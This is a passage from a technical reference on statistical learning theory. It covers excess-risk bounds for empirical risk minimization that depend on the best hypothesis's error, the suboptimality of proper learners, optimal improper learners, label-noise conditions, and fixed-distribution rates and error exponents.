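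## Bounds that use the best hypothesis's error, 1974 to 2026: where ERM stops being optimal

Learning is hardest when the coins are nearly fair. In the running example their bias is about 0.02, so even the best hypothesis misclassifies 49 per cent of fresh examples. In most applications one hopes for a much smaller L*, and small error rates are easier to estimate. The empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis with risk p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). For n = 10,000 this is 0.005 at p = 1/2 but only 0.001 at p = 0.01, whereas a bound of order √(d/n) is the same in both cases.

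### Relative deviations

Vapnik and Chervonenkis allowed for this in their 1974 book by measuring each deviation against the square root of the risk. In the form now usually quoted, the inequality is

P( sup (R(h) − Rₙ(h))/√R(h) > ε ) ≤ 4·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/4).

The proof again compares the training sample with a ghost sample. If some hypothesis has too high a risk relative to its empirical risk, its number of errors on the ghost sample is at least its mean with probability at least 1/4, which gives the factor 4. When it does reach its mean, we can replace the risk in the numerator by the ghost error rate, and the risk under the square root by the average of the two error rates.

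Suppose the 2n examples are fixed and coin tosses decide which member of each pair belongs to which sample. If a hypothesis errs on K of the 2n examples, the difference between its two error counts is a sum of at most K random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, this difference exceeds s with probability at most exp(−s²/(2K)). The permitted difference is s = nε·√(K/(2n)), so K cancels and the bound is exp(−nε²/4) for every pattern of errors. The permitted difference is therefore smaller for a hypothesis with fewer errors, with the same bound on the failure probability.

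Solving for the risk, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √(A·Rₙ(h)) + A, where A = (4/n)·( ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ) ).

In the running example A is 0.036. If ERM finds a hypothesis with no training errors, its risk is at most 0.036 on 95 per cent of samples, whereas the 1971 inequality gives only 0.27. For larger L* we also need a bound on the empirical risk of h*, which we get from Bernstein's inequality. The resulting bound on the excess risk of ERM is 0.049 for L* = 0.01, 0.092 for L* = 0.1 and 0.14 for L* = 0.3. The best bound that ignores L* was 0.15, so taking L* into account helps little once it is above 0.3.

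### The realizable setting

If L* = 0, ERM always returns a consistent hypothesis, one without training errors. A bad consistent hypothesis, with risk above u, makes at least nu/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2, provided that nu is not too small. All these errors must have landed in the ghost half by chance, which has probability at most 2^(−nu/2) for each pattern. The union bound gives

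P( R(ĥ) > u ) ≤ 2·S(2n)·2^(−nu/2).

Devroye and Lugosi credit this improvement on an earlier exponent of nu/4 to Blumer and colleagues. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5 per cent it gives u = 0.026. In general, the risk of ERM is at most of order

( d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) )/n.

Halving the risk now takes slightly more than twice as many examples, instead of four times as many. But this bound again contains the logarithm that chaining removed from the agnostic bound, and a better proof cannot remove it from this one.

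To see why, take a set of d hidden points and m ordinary points. The class contains every hypothesis that predicts 0 at exactly d of these m + d points, which we call its marked points, and 1 at the rest. Its VC dimension is d when m ≥ d. Each ordinary point has probability 1/m, each hidden point has probability zero, and every label is 1, so the hypothesis that marks the hidden points has risk zero.

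A proper learner must also mark d points. It should mark points that are missing from the sample, but some ordinary points are missing too. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and m = 2,440, about 40 ordinary points are missing on average, so there are about 50 unseen points, and the learner cannot distinguish the ten hidden ones from the rest. If the hidden set was drawn at random, about eight of the learner's ten marks are wrong, and its mean risk is 8/2,440, or 0.0033.

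For larger n/d we can choose m so that m·ln(m/d) = n. About d ordinary points then remain unseen, half of the marks are wrong, and the mean risk is about

d/(2m) = d·ln(m/d)/(2n).

The logarithm comes from having to find d hidden points among the many that the sample misses by chance. An improper learner can avoid this search by predicting 1 everywhere, which is always correct here, although no hypothesis in H does so.

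Improper learners can avoid the logarithm for every class. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used the one-inclusion graph to construct a learner whose mean risk is at most d/(n+1), about 0.001 in the running example. Steve Hanneke proved the first tail bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n much later, in 2016, building on work by Hans Simon. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* lists simpler learners that have since reached the same order, including bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random subsamples, and a majority vote among three ERM classifiers.

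### ERM between the two settings

For general L*, the corresponding bound for ERM follows from a 2001 result by Li, Long and Srinivasan. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

√( L*·(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + ( d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) )/n.

When L* is a constant, the first term gives the familiar √(d/n). When L* = 0, only the second remains.

The factor ln(1/L*) comes from chaining. Among hypotheses with risk near L*, the errors have variance of order L*, so starting the chain with representatives much further than L* apart gains nothing. By Haussler's bound, there are about (c/L*)ᵈ representatives at distance L*. The first step therefore contributes on the order of √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) to the bound, and later contributions shrink geometrically. In the worst-case bound, the chain starts at a constant separation, so the logarithm is also constant.

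Lower bounds that hold for all learners do not contain this factor. Such a bound needs only a small change to the biased coins. Of the ten shattered points, let nine have a combined probability of 0.023 and coins of bias 0.15, and let the tenth have a fixed label. The best risk is then about 0.01. Only about 230 of the 10,000 examples fall on the nine points with coins, so every learner often misjudges some of these coins, but a wrong guess matters only when one of these rare points appears. The best learner's mean excess risk is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0054 when all ten points have nearly fair coins.

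In general, the rare points have combined probability of about 2L*, and the learner has about 2L*·n examples there. Its mean excess risk on them is of order √(d/(L*·n)), which contributes √(L*·d/n) to the whole. For the confidence term, Devroye and Lugosi show that for u ≤ L* ≤ 1/4 every learner has excess risk of at least u with probability at least

¼·exp(−4nu²/L*)

on some distribution with best risk L*. At L* = 0.01 and a probability of 5 per cent, this gives u = 0.0006.

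Together with the realizable lower bounds, these constructions, which Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's 1996 textbook also contains, show that on some distribution every learner has with probability at least δ an excess risk of at least a constant times

√( L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + ( d + ln(1/δ) )/n.

The upper bound for ERM exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to √ln(1/L*) in the first term and up to ln(n/d) in the second. At L* = 0.01, √ln(1/L*) is about 2.1. Until 2024 it was unclear whether the gap arose because ERM was suboptimal, because its analysis was loose, or because the lower bound was too low.

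### What a proper learner pays

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* proves that ERM and every other proper learner are suboptimal when the bound takes the best hypothesis's error into account. The example resembles the one for the realizable setting, except that the hidden points now occur, though less often than the others.

There are u points, where u is about d/L*. Each hypothesis again marks exactly d points, predicting 0 on those and 1 elsewhere. The label is always 1, so a hypothesis is wrong exactly at its marked points. Each point in a hidden set of d points has probability (1−α)/u, slightly less than 1/u, and every other point has slightly more than 1/u. The best hypothesis marks the hidden set, so its risk is L* = (1−α)·d/u.

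All the labels are the same, so the learner can use only how often each point appears in the sample. If the hidden set is drawn at random, a proper learner's best strategy is to mark the d points that appear least often, which is what ERM does.

Each point appears about n/u times, give or take √(n/u). For two given points, one hidden and one ordinary, the counts would usually reveal which is which once the difference in their means, αn/u, is a few times √(n/u). But the learner has to find d points among d/L*, and chance produces some very low counts among so many. A normal variable falls √(2·ln(u/d)) standard deviations or more below its mean with probability of at most d/u, and not much less. The d lowest counts among the ordinary points therefore lie roughly

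√( 2·(n/u)·ln(u/d) )

below the average. Unless the hidden points have a larger deficit than this, ordinary points will take up many of the places on the learner's list. The deficit αn/u can thus be of order √((n/u)·ln(u/d)) before the learner gets at least half of the list right.

Each wrong mark costs at least α/u. With half of the marks wrong, the excess risk is at least αd/(2u). Inserting the largest suitable α and u ≈ d/L* gives an excess risk of order

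√( L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n ),

which matches the first term of the upper bound for ERM. With biased coins the learner made d separate choices between two labels. Here it makes d choices from a list that grows like d/L*, and ln(1/L*) is the price of the longer list.

The proof also gives a tail bound. By Chebyshev's and Markov's inequalities, with probability at least 15/16, at most d/4 of the hidden points have counts more than about eight standard deviations below their mean. With probability at least 1/8, at least d/2 ordinary points have counts below that level. Both happen with probability at least 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, and then at least half of the marks go to ordinary points. So for every proper learner there is a distribution on which the excess risk is of the stated order with probability at least 1/16. The theorem covers every L* between C·d·ln(n/d)/n and 1/C, for some constant C that the paper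 does not compute.

We can estimate the effect in the running example. Let L* = 0.01, and suppose there are ten hidden points with ten examples each on average and 550 ordinary points with eighteen each. The ten lowest counts then belong to about four hidden points and six ordinary ones. Each wrong mark adds 0.0008 to the excess risk, so the mean excess risk is about 0.0049. This is six times the excess risk that the coins make unavoidable for any learner at the same L*.

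| d = 10, n = 10,000 | L* near 1/2 | L* = 0.01 | L* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on the excess risk of ERM, on 95% of samples | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| Mean excess risk that some class forces on every proper learner | 0.0068 | 0.0049 | 0.0033 |
| Mean excess risk that every class forces on every learner | 0.0054 | 0.0008 | 0.00017 |

At this sample size, a small L* helps a proper learner little on the hardest classes. As L* decreases from near 1/2 to 0, the known lower bound for proper learners falls by half, while the one for all learners falls by a factor of more than thirty.

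### Disagreeing experts

The same paper gives an improper learner that avoids the factor √ln(1/L*) for most values of L*. It is based on distinguishing two cases for the hypotheses that ERM might plausibly return, all of which have risk close to L*.

Suppose first that any two of these hypotheses disagree with probability at most about L*/ln(1/L*). Because their errors rarely differ, the difference has low variance, which cancels the logarithm and makes ERM good enough.

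Otherwise two of them disagree with some larger probability q. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, and both have risk close to L*, so they are both wrong with probability only about L* − q/2. This makes the learning problem easier on the objects where they agree. The learner sets aside the objects on which they disagree and looks for another such pair among the rest. After on the order of ln(1/L*)·ln ln(1/L*) rounds, the best risk on the remaining objects has dropped to L*/ln(1/L*), which is low enough that ERM's extra logarithm does no harm.

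The objects set aside have a total probability of at most 8L*. The learner runs ERM separately on the roughly L*·n examples in this region, where the ordinary bound for ERM gives an excess risk of order √(d/(L*·n)). Weighted by the region's probability, this adds only order √(L*·d/n) to the overall excess risk. The learner classifies a new object with one of the two ERM hypotheses, depending on whether any of the learner's pairs disagree on that object.

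The excess risk is, up to a constant, at most

√( L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + ln⁵(n/d)·( d + ln(1/δ) )/n.

The first term is optimal, but the second is worse than the corresponding term in ERM's bound because the learner has to divide its examples among the rounds. In the running example, where n/d = 1,000, the fifth power of the logarithm is about 15,700, so the second term exceeds 1 even with a constant of 1.

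Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas dealt with very small L* in 2025. In May 2026, Kontorovich and Larsen wrote in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* that the only range of L* still unresolved was between d/n and d·ln⁹(n/d)/n.

### An optimal learner for every L*

Mathiasen and colleagues closed this range in August 2026. Their learner is deterministic and improper, and it needs to know neither L* nor δ. For every distribution, every n and every δ, its excess risk is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

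2·10⁸·( √( L*·(d + ln(48/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n ).

Apart from constants this equals the lower bound for all learners.

The proof begins with a leave-one-out game, in which the learner sees n objects and all but one of their labels, and must predict the missing label. Consider the graph of all 2ⁿ labellings of the objects, with an edge between any two that differ at a single object. The visible labels leave two possible labellings, which are the ends of one edge, and the learner must pick one. A prediction rule therefore gives every edge a direction, pointing to the end it picks. If we hide each label in turn, the number of mistakes the rule makes on a given labelling is the number of edges that point away from it.

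In the realizable setting, only the labellings that H produces matter. The graph on these labellings has at most d edges per labelling, so one can direct its edges with at most d pointing away from each labelling. In the agnostic setting, any labelling may be the true one. Let ρ be the smallest number of errors that a hypothesis in H makes on it. A rule that competes with the best hypothesis is allowed ρ mistakes plus a little more. Long had already directed the edges of the whole graph, but the bound behind his construction was 15·(d + ρ). The factor of 15 on ρ is harmless when L* is at most of order d/n, but for larger L* it allows a risk of 15·L* instead of L* plus a small excess.

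The new argument uses ERM itself to reduce the coefficient of ρ to 1. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each object, run ERM on the objects that come up heads, and use the fitted hypothesis to predict the labels of the others. The weight for a given labelling and object is the probability that this prediction is wrong, given that the object's coin came up tails. The hypothesis is fitted without that object's label, so it makes the same prediction at both ends of the edge and is wrong at exactly one of them. The weights at the two ends therefore add up to 1, as if each edge pointed partly one way and partly the other.

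For any set D of objects, the sum of a labelling's weights over D is at most

ρ + 60·√(d·|D|),

where |D| is the number of objects in D. The first term is the error of the best hypothesis, and chaining gives the second. A theorem of Philip Hall on matchings then turns the divided edges into edges with a single direction. To apply it, one has to count the edges inside every possible group of labellings, so the bound must hold for every D and not just for all n objects together. In the result, at most

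ρ + 120·√(dρ) + 7,202·d

edges point away from any labelling. Dividing by n gives the optimal order for the average number of leave-one-out mistakes.

That bound applies to the mean risk, and bounding the tail requires a separate argument. Even in the realizable setting, some one-inclusion rules with optimal mean risk have tails no better than Markov's inequality guarantees. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore divide the sample into thirds. They train the rule on the first k examples, then the first k + 1, and so on up to the first 2k − 1, where k is about n/3, and average the predictions. Each example in the second third is a fresh test of the rule trained on the examples before it, and concentration inequalities for such sequences show that the average risk is rarely far from its mean.

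The average prediction is a number between −1 and 1, which the learner must convert to a label. A majority vote could double the risk, which would not matter when L* = 0 but would make the bound too weak when L* > 0. The learner instead uses the last third of the sample to choose a cut-off by ERM over all possible cut-offs. The classifiers these cut-offs define are nested, like thresholds on a line, so this step adds no logarithm to the bound.

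The result settles the order of the best possible excess risk, but its constant is far too large for the bound to be informative at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only beyond 3.4 billion examples when L* = 0, and beyond about 7·10¹⁵ when L* = 0.01. The learner improves on ERM by a factor of √ln(1/L*), which is 2.1 at L* = 0.01 and 3.7 at L* = 10⁻⁶. The learner would also be hard to run, because it directs the edges of a graph whose number of vertices doubles with every example. Nobody has shown that it beats ERM at any realistic sample size.

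### When half-spaces need the logarithm

The class of hypotheses that mark exactly d points was constructed for the proof. Kontorovich and Larsen find that whether the logarithms also appear for half-spaces depends on whether the boundary can be shifted.

For half-spaces with an arbitrary boundary in k ≥ 2 dimensions, the logarithms are unavoidable. For some distribution, with at least a constant probability, there is a half-space with no training errors but risk of order k·ln(n/k)/n, and ERM may return it. In the plane, for example, suppose m equally likely points lie on a circle and are all labelled 1. A line can separate any one of them from the rest. If m is of order n/ln n, the sample will often miss at least one point, and the half-plane that gets only that point wrong has risk of order (ln n)/n.

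Lines through the origin behave differently. They cannot cut off a single point of a circle around the origin, because each of them halves the circle. As such a line turns away from the correct one in a given direction, the region where the two classifiers disagree only grows. A consistent line with risk above u must leave a region of probability at least u without examples, and nesting means that only one critical region for each direction of rotation matters. The probability of such a line is therefore at most 2·(1−u)ⁿ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent line has risk at most

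ln(2/δ)/n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 5 per cent, this is 0.0004. The general bound for VC dimension 2, which this class has, gives 0.007.

Lines through the origin also avoid the factor √ln(1/L*), except that a bound for all risk levels at once contains ln ln n in place of the usual logarithm. Among classifiers whose risks lie within a factor of two of each other, the deviation is of the same order as for a single classifier. Covering all risk levels takes about log₂ n such bands, and chance may produce an unusually large deviation in any of them. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that the ln ln n term is necessary. They believe this is the first proof that a guarantee for all risk levels must have a larger error bound than one for a single level.

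These results are about uniform convergence, and therefore about the worst half-space that fits the data. They do not show that every proper learner's sample size must include the logarithmic factor. The support vector machine, which chooses the separating half-space farthest from the nearest examples, has an essentially optimal sample size in the realizable setting, according to earlier work cited alongside these results.

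### Bounded label noise

A small L* is not the only thing that makes learning faster. Suppose the label of every object is a coin with a bias of at least b in one direction or the other, and the classifier that always predicts the more likely label belongs to H. With b = 1/2, the best risk may be as high as 1/4, so the bounds in terms of L* are still of order √(d/n). But Massart and Nédélec prove that for b > √(d/n) the mean excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

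(d/(nb))·( 1 + ln(nb²/d) ).

For b = 1/2 in the running example, this expression is 0.013, while √(d/n) is 0.032. With a hundred times as many examples, they fall to 0.00022 and 0.0032.

The gain comes from a link between excess risk and variance. If a hypothesis disagrees with h* with probability q, its excess risk v is at least bq, because each disagreement adds at least b to the expected error on average. The difference between the two hypotheses' errors is non-zero only where they disagree, so its variance is at most q and hence at most v/b. Leaving out logarithms, the empirical comparison of such hypotheses with h* is off by about √(v·d/(bn)). ERM can prefer one of them to h* only if this error is at least v, which means v is at most about d/(bn). Without the noise condition, a hypothesis could disagree with h* on half of all objects and still have almost no excess risk, because the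 labels of those objects could be nearly fair coin flips.

The matching lower bound, for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 2 and n ≥ d, is a constant times the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(nb). Its order follows from giving d − 1 of the shattered points probability 1/(nb²) each and labelling them with coins of bias b. Each point then has about 1/b² examples, too few to determine the sign of its bias reliably. A wrong guess adds b/(nb²) = 1/(nb) to the error, and the learner makes such mistakes on a constant fraction of the d − 1 points.

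The class again determines whether the logarithm in the upper bound is needed. It is not needed for the class of all labellings of d points, because the sample never shows more than 2ᵈ different patterns. For the class of all sets of d points in an infinite domain, Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound with the same logarithm, multiplied by 1 − b. They do not know whether the factor 1 − b is necessary. The same lower bound holds for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, because in k dimensions one can place any number of points so that half-spaces cut off every subset of up to k/2 of them.

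An improper learner, which may return a classifier outside H, cannot do much better here. Replacing its classifier with the nearest hypothesis in H at most doubles the distance from h*. When all the relevant coins have the same bias b, the excess risk is b times that distance, so it also at most doubles. This argument works only if the best of all classifiers is in H. In the lower bound for proper learners at fixed L*, the labels have no noise, but H lacks the classifier that predicts 1 everywhere, so the fast rate does not apply and an improper learner can have a large advantage.

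The theorem behind the bound on the mean also controls the tail, but it multiplies the whole bound by ln(1/δ). Giné and Koltchinskii (2006), in *Concentration Inequalities and Asymptotic Results for Ratio Type Empirical Processes*, separate the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

( d·ln τ + ln(1/δ) )/(nb),

where τ measures how widely the hypotheses close to h* are scattered. For a distance r, it is the probability of the region where at least one hypothesis within distance r of h* disagrees with h*, divided by r. The bound uses r = d/(nb²).

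Since no probability exceeds 1, τ is at most 1/r, which recovers Massart and Nédélec's logarithm. τ is this large when the hypotheses near h* differ from it in many different places, as with sets of d points in a large domain. For lines through the origin, rotating the line further from h* in either direction only enlarges the region where the two disagree, so τ is at most 2 for every distribution. For balls or rectangles in a cube, τ also stays bounded as n grows if the objects have a density bounded above and away from zero, and h* has positive probability of predicting 1. The excess risk is then of order 1/n, with no logarithm, for any fixed b.

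## Tails for one fixed distribution, 1998 to 2026

A learner usually collects more and more data from one distribution, but in the worst-case lower bounds the bad distribution may change with n. To find out how the tail falls as data accumulate, we have to fix the distribution and then let n grow.

At n = 10,000, the majority vote is wrong on 5 per cent of samples from a coin of bias 0.0164. With 40,000 flips of the same coin, it is wrong on only 0.05 per cent of samples, and with 100,000 flips on about one in ten million. The corresponding worst-case bound falls much more slowly, from 0.0164 to 0.0082 and then 0.0052, because the worst case is a less biased coin at each larger sample size.

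Every finite class behaves like the coin. Let g be the gap between L* and the next smallest risk in the class. ERM has a positive excess risk only if it returns a hypothesis at least g worse than the best one, so by the finite-class bound

P( R(ĥ) > L* ) ≤ 2N·exp(−ng²/2).

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) uses this argument to show that the mean excess risk of ERM falls exponentially for every distribution. The gap g depends on the distribution and may be tiny, so the result does not contradict the worst-case bounds.

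They also prove that no learner can do better than an exponential rate. Suppose one coin shows 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. For each n from 5 upwards, every learner has a mean excess risk above e⁻ⁿ/3 on at least one of the coins. Since there are only two coins, each learner must exceed this bound on the same coin for infinitely many n.

For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, the log-free bound already gives an exponential tail at any fixed threshold u. Fixing the distribution can improve the exponent and can also let the threshold shrink faster than 1/√n at the same failure probability.

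### Targets that stay hard

In the realizable setting, every learner has a mean risk of at least order d/n on some distribution that may depend on n. Antos and Lugosi asked for which classes this still holds when the distribution and the target (the hypothesis in H that gives the correct labels) are fixed for all n.

It fails for finite classes, which can have arbitrarily large VC dimension. It even fails for a class of infinite VC dimension, in which each hypothesis predicts 1 on a finite set of real numbers and 0 elsewhere. A learner for this class can predict 1 at the points it has seen with label 1 and 0 everywhere else. It errs only on points of the target set that are missing from the sample, and a sample of size n misses a point of probability p with probability (1−p)ⁿ.

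This example depends on the target being a finite set. Suppose instead that every positive integer has positive probability and label 1. L* is still 0, because finite sets can cover all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability. But the learner's risk is now the total probability of the integers it has not seen, which can fall arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

For many geometric classes the lower bound survives. Antos and Lugosi start with k separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1, with uniformly distributed objects and one threshold on each copy. This class has VC dimension k. For every learner there is a single target such that, however small ε > 0 is,

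E R > (1 − ε)·k/(2n) for infinitely many n.

The one-inclusion learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has a mean risk of at most k/(n+1) here, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about two.

The proof draws the k thresholds at random, once, before any sampling. After n examples, the learner can narrow each threshold down only to the gap between two neighbouring examples. The gap around a threshold has a mean probability of about 2/n, twice that of a typical gap, because a random threshold is more likely to land in a long gap. The learner's best guess is the middle of the gap, which is on average a quarter of the gap's length from the threshold. Each copy therefore adds about 1/(2n) to the risk.

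That calculation gives an average over targets, and different targets could account for it at different sample sizes. Antos and Lugosi show that this can happen with hypotheses that each predict 1 at a single positive integer. For a suitable distribution and random targets, the average risk is at least of order n^(−5/2), but there is a learner whose risk falls exponentially for every fixed target. At each sample size n, the average comes mostly from targets that have not yet appeared in the sample, but every target eventually appears.

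For thresholds, they rule this out with a stability condition. For every target, the part of the risk they count is at most about four times its average over targets. No target can then account for the average through rare, enormous errors, and by Fatou's lemma there is some target for which this part of the risk is at least close to the average infinitely often.

The result carries over to any class that can cut k disjoint curves at k independently chosen places. For half-spaces, k is the dimension of the space. For ellipsoids and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, k is twice the dimension, and for neural networks with m hidden threshold units it is m times the dimension. Half-spaces in nine dimensions therefore have a lower bound of nearly 4.5/n. This would be 0.00045 at n = 10,000, but the theorem guarantees the bound only for infinitely many sample sizes, which may not include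 10,000.

The same method bounds the number of mistakes a learner makes when it predicts each label from all earlier examples. For some fixed target, the expected number of mistakes exceeds (1 − ε)·(k/2)·ln n for infinitely many n. Some learner makes at most d·ln(n+1) + 1 mistakes on average.

Antos and Lugosi also prove a tail version. For every γ ≥ 0 and every learner, there is a fixed target such that

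P( R ≥ γ/n ) ≥ (1 − ε)·½·P( Y < k ) for infinitely many n,

where Y is a Poisson variable with mean 5.545·γ. Poisson probabilities appear because the gaps around the k thresholds have nearly exponential lengths, and a sum of k exponential variables has a Poisson-type tail. For half-spaces in nine dimensions, the risk is at least 1/n on about 44 per cent of samples and at least 2/n on about 11 per cent. The factor ½ and the constant 5.545 are not the best possible. Antos and Lugosi note that a longer proof would reduce 5.545 to slightly more than 2.

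### Exponents that depend on the distribution

In the agnostic setting, the best exponent for the uniform deviation that holds for all distributions is 2nε², which comes from events of probability 1/2. Vayatis and Azencott improve it for restricted families of distributions. Let p < 1/2 be the risk closest to 1/2 that any hypothesis can have under the distributions considered. For small enough ε and large enough nε², the uniform deviation exceeds ε with probability at most

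K·(nε²)ᵈ·exp( −(1 − β)·nΛ ),

where K depends only on d, β > 0 can be as small as one likes, and

Λ = (p+ε)·ln((p+ε)/p) + (1−p−ε)·ln((1−p−ε)/(1−p)).

Λ is the exact exponent for the chance that a single event's frequency exceeds its probability p by ε. For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, Λ is 0.0122, whereas 2ε² is 0.005.

The hypotheses with risks nearest 1/2 determine the exponent because their empirical risks fluctuate most. *The Role of Critical Sets in Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theory* (Vayatis, 2000) calls the corresponding events critical sets and uses them to estimate the VC dimension and the multiplicative constant by simulation. *About the rate function in concentration inequalities* (Marchina, 2019) extends such exponents to suprema over classes of bounded functions.

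Such bounds give almost no gain for ERM if H contains a hypothesis with risk 1/2, because then p = 1/2. This holds even when L* is so small that ERM would practically never return that hypothesis.

We get a better exponent by comparing each hypothesis h directly with the best one, h*. Let q₁ be the probability that only h errs and q₀ the smaller probability that only h* errs. ERM can prefer h to h* only if the sample contains at least as many examples of the second kind as of the first. The probability of this falls like exp(−nD), where

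D = −ln( 1 − (√q₁ − √q₀)² ).

For a single coin of bias b, D is ½·ln(1/(1−b²)), the exact rate for the majority vote.

Hendel and Feder (2024), in *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning*, apply this idea to problems with noiseless labels produced by a function outside H. In their example, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 between 0.6 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere. Each hypothesis predicts 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The best threshold is 0.6, with risk 0.1. Its main competitor is the threshold 1, which predicts 0 everywhere and has risk 0.3. ERM can choose the competitor only if at least as many examples fall between 0.9 and 1 as between 0.6 and 0.9. With q₁ = 0.3 and q₀ = 0.1, D is 0.0551.

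Their theorem gives the exponent of P(excess risk > u) as

min( u/4, D ),

where D now allows for all competitors together. In general, D is the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution and any distribution under which ERM would prefer a competitor.

The theorem requires that H has finite VC dimension and contains the limits of its sequences, and that the best hypothesis, h*, is unique. It also requires that ERM converges to h* in probability and that u is small (below 0.2 in the example). The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that every hypothesis close enough to h* errs wherever h* errs. For instance, moving the threshold slightly away from 0.6 adds errors near 0.6 and corrects none of the old ones. Hendel and Feder prove stability for hypotheses that change their prediction at most k times along a line, if the true label changes only finitely often. Stability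 holds for half-spaces only in some cases.

At u = 0.1, the formula gives 0.025, and a Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound gives u²/32 = 0.0003. Hendel and Feder state their formula as an equality, but u/4 comes from a worst-case upper bound for the realizable setting, so the true exponent can be larger, as it is in the example. If ERM does not choose the competitor, its excess risk can exceed 0.1 only if there are no examples in the interval of probability 0.1 just below the best threshold or in the one just above it. The probability of this has exponent −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the exact exponent is the smaller one, 0.0551, which comes from choosing the competitor. At that rate, the tail shrinks tenfold for about every 42 additional examples. The formula guarantees this only for every 92, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis exponent only for every 7,400.

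For u below about 0.05, the empty stretch near the best threshold is the more likely cause of failure. The exponent is then −ln(1 − u), or roughly u, and the excess risk at failure probability δ is of order ln(1/δ)/n, as in the realizable setting. The excess risk can have the same order even when labels are noisy. If labels near the best threshold are correct with probability 0.8, as in the small example at the start of this reference, the formula for D gives an exponent of about u/3.

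### Near-ties

The exponent D is smallest for hypotheses that often disagree with h* but have almost the same risk. If a hypothesis ties exactly with h*, both have zero excess risk, but a near-tie can keep ERM's excess risk at order 1/√n even if there are only two hypotheses.

In *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, Mendelson (2008) studies near-ties in function learning. Unlike in binary classification, the hypotheses and the target T are real-valued functions, and the learner sees the exact values of T at the sample points. The risk of a hypothesis f is its mean loss, for example the mean of (f(x) − T(x))².

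For example, suppose the learner must choose between the constant functions 1 and −1, and T is 1 on half of the objects and −1 on the other half, so the two constants are tied. Replacing T by (1−λ)T + λ, for a small λ > 0, moves the target slightly towards the constant 1. That constant becomes the unique best choice, and the other has an excess risk of 4λ. ERM chooses −1 whenever the target's average value on the sample is negative. With λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this happens on about 16 per cent of samples, each time with an excess risk of 0.04. Although the target has no noise, choosing the objects at random has the same effect as flipping a coin.

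Mendelson's proof follows this pattern for much richer classes. It starts from a target with at least two best approximations f* and f₁ and moves the target a distance of order 1/√n towards f*.

- The mean loss of f₁ is then only of order 1/√n above that of f*, while the difference between their losses still has a variance of constant order. With probability at least 1/4, f₁ therefore has a smaller empirical loss than f* by at least a constant times 1/√n.
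- Functions with a very small excess risk must lie close to f*. With probability at least 5/6, none of them has an equally large advantage on the sample.

Both happen with probability at least 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, and ERM then has an excess risk of at least c/√n, where c depends on the class and the original target. The result holds only when n is large enough and the class satisfies a uniform version of the central limit theorem. Making the class smaller does not remove the slow rate as long as the tie remains.

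Lecué and Mendelson (2010), in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, relate c to the number and variety of tied functions. For the squared loss, they replace each tied function's loss difference from f* with a normal variable, keeping all variances and covariances, and define H as the expected maximum of these variables. If f* is isolated from the other functions in the class, the excess risk is of order H/√n with at least a constant probability. For M tied functions whose loss differences are nearly uncorrelated, H grows like √(ln M), so the excess risk is larger with many near-ties than with one.

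In binary classification, the target takes only the values 0 and 1, so we cannot move it by one per cent, and the biased coins create the near-tie by changing the label probabilities. In both settings, the target that is hard at one sample size becomes easy at larger ones. Mendelson writes that "the guilty party truly changes with the sample size". If λ stays fixed and the class is small enough, the error of ERM eventually falls faster than 1/√n.

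### The possible rates of ERM

One distribution can still contain near-ties at infinitely many scales if the class is infinite. Let H contain the hypothesis that predicts 0 everywhere and, for each positive integer k, the hypothesis that predicts 1 only at k. Let object k have probability pₖ and a random label with bias bₖ towards 0. Predicting 0 everywhere is best, and predicting 1 at k raises the error by pₖbₖ.

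When n is near 1/(pₖbₖ²), object k has appeared about 1/bₖ² times, and its ones outnumber its zeros on about 16 per cent of samples. If the probabilities pₖ fall fast enough, later objects rarely interfere. ERM then has, with at least a constant probability, an excess risk of at least

pₖbₖ = √(pₖ/n).

As k grows, pₖ tends to zero, so these excess risks are of smaller order than 1/√n. But we can make the biases bₖ as small as we like, which makes the bad sample sizes larger without changing pₖ, so the improvement over 1/√n can be as slow as we like.

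Hanneke and Xu show that this example's behaviour is typical. Every infinite class has an eluder sequence, a sequence of labelled objects such that for each k some hypothesis agrees with the first k − 1 labels and disagrees with the k-th. Placing coins of decreasing bias along this sequence gives the lower bound. They also prove a matching upper bound when d is finite. The excess risk of ERM is of order √(q/n), where q, the probability that ĥ disagrees with a best classifier, tends to zero as n grows.

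For every class with at least three hypotheses, the mean excess risk of ERM thus has one of three rates. The class determines which one, but the constants may depend on the distribution.

| Hypothesis class | Worst distribution for each n | One fixed distribution | One fixed distribution with L* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite | 1/√n | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | 1/n or (ln n)/n |
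| Infinite VC dimension | does not tend to zero | arbitrarily slow or worse | arbitrarily slow or worse |

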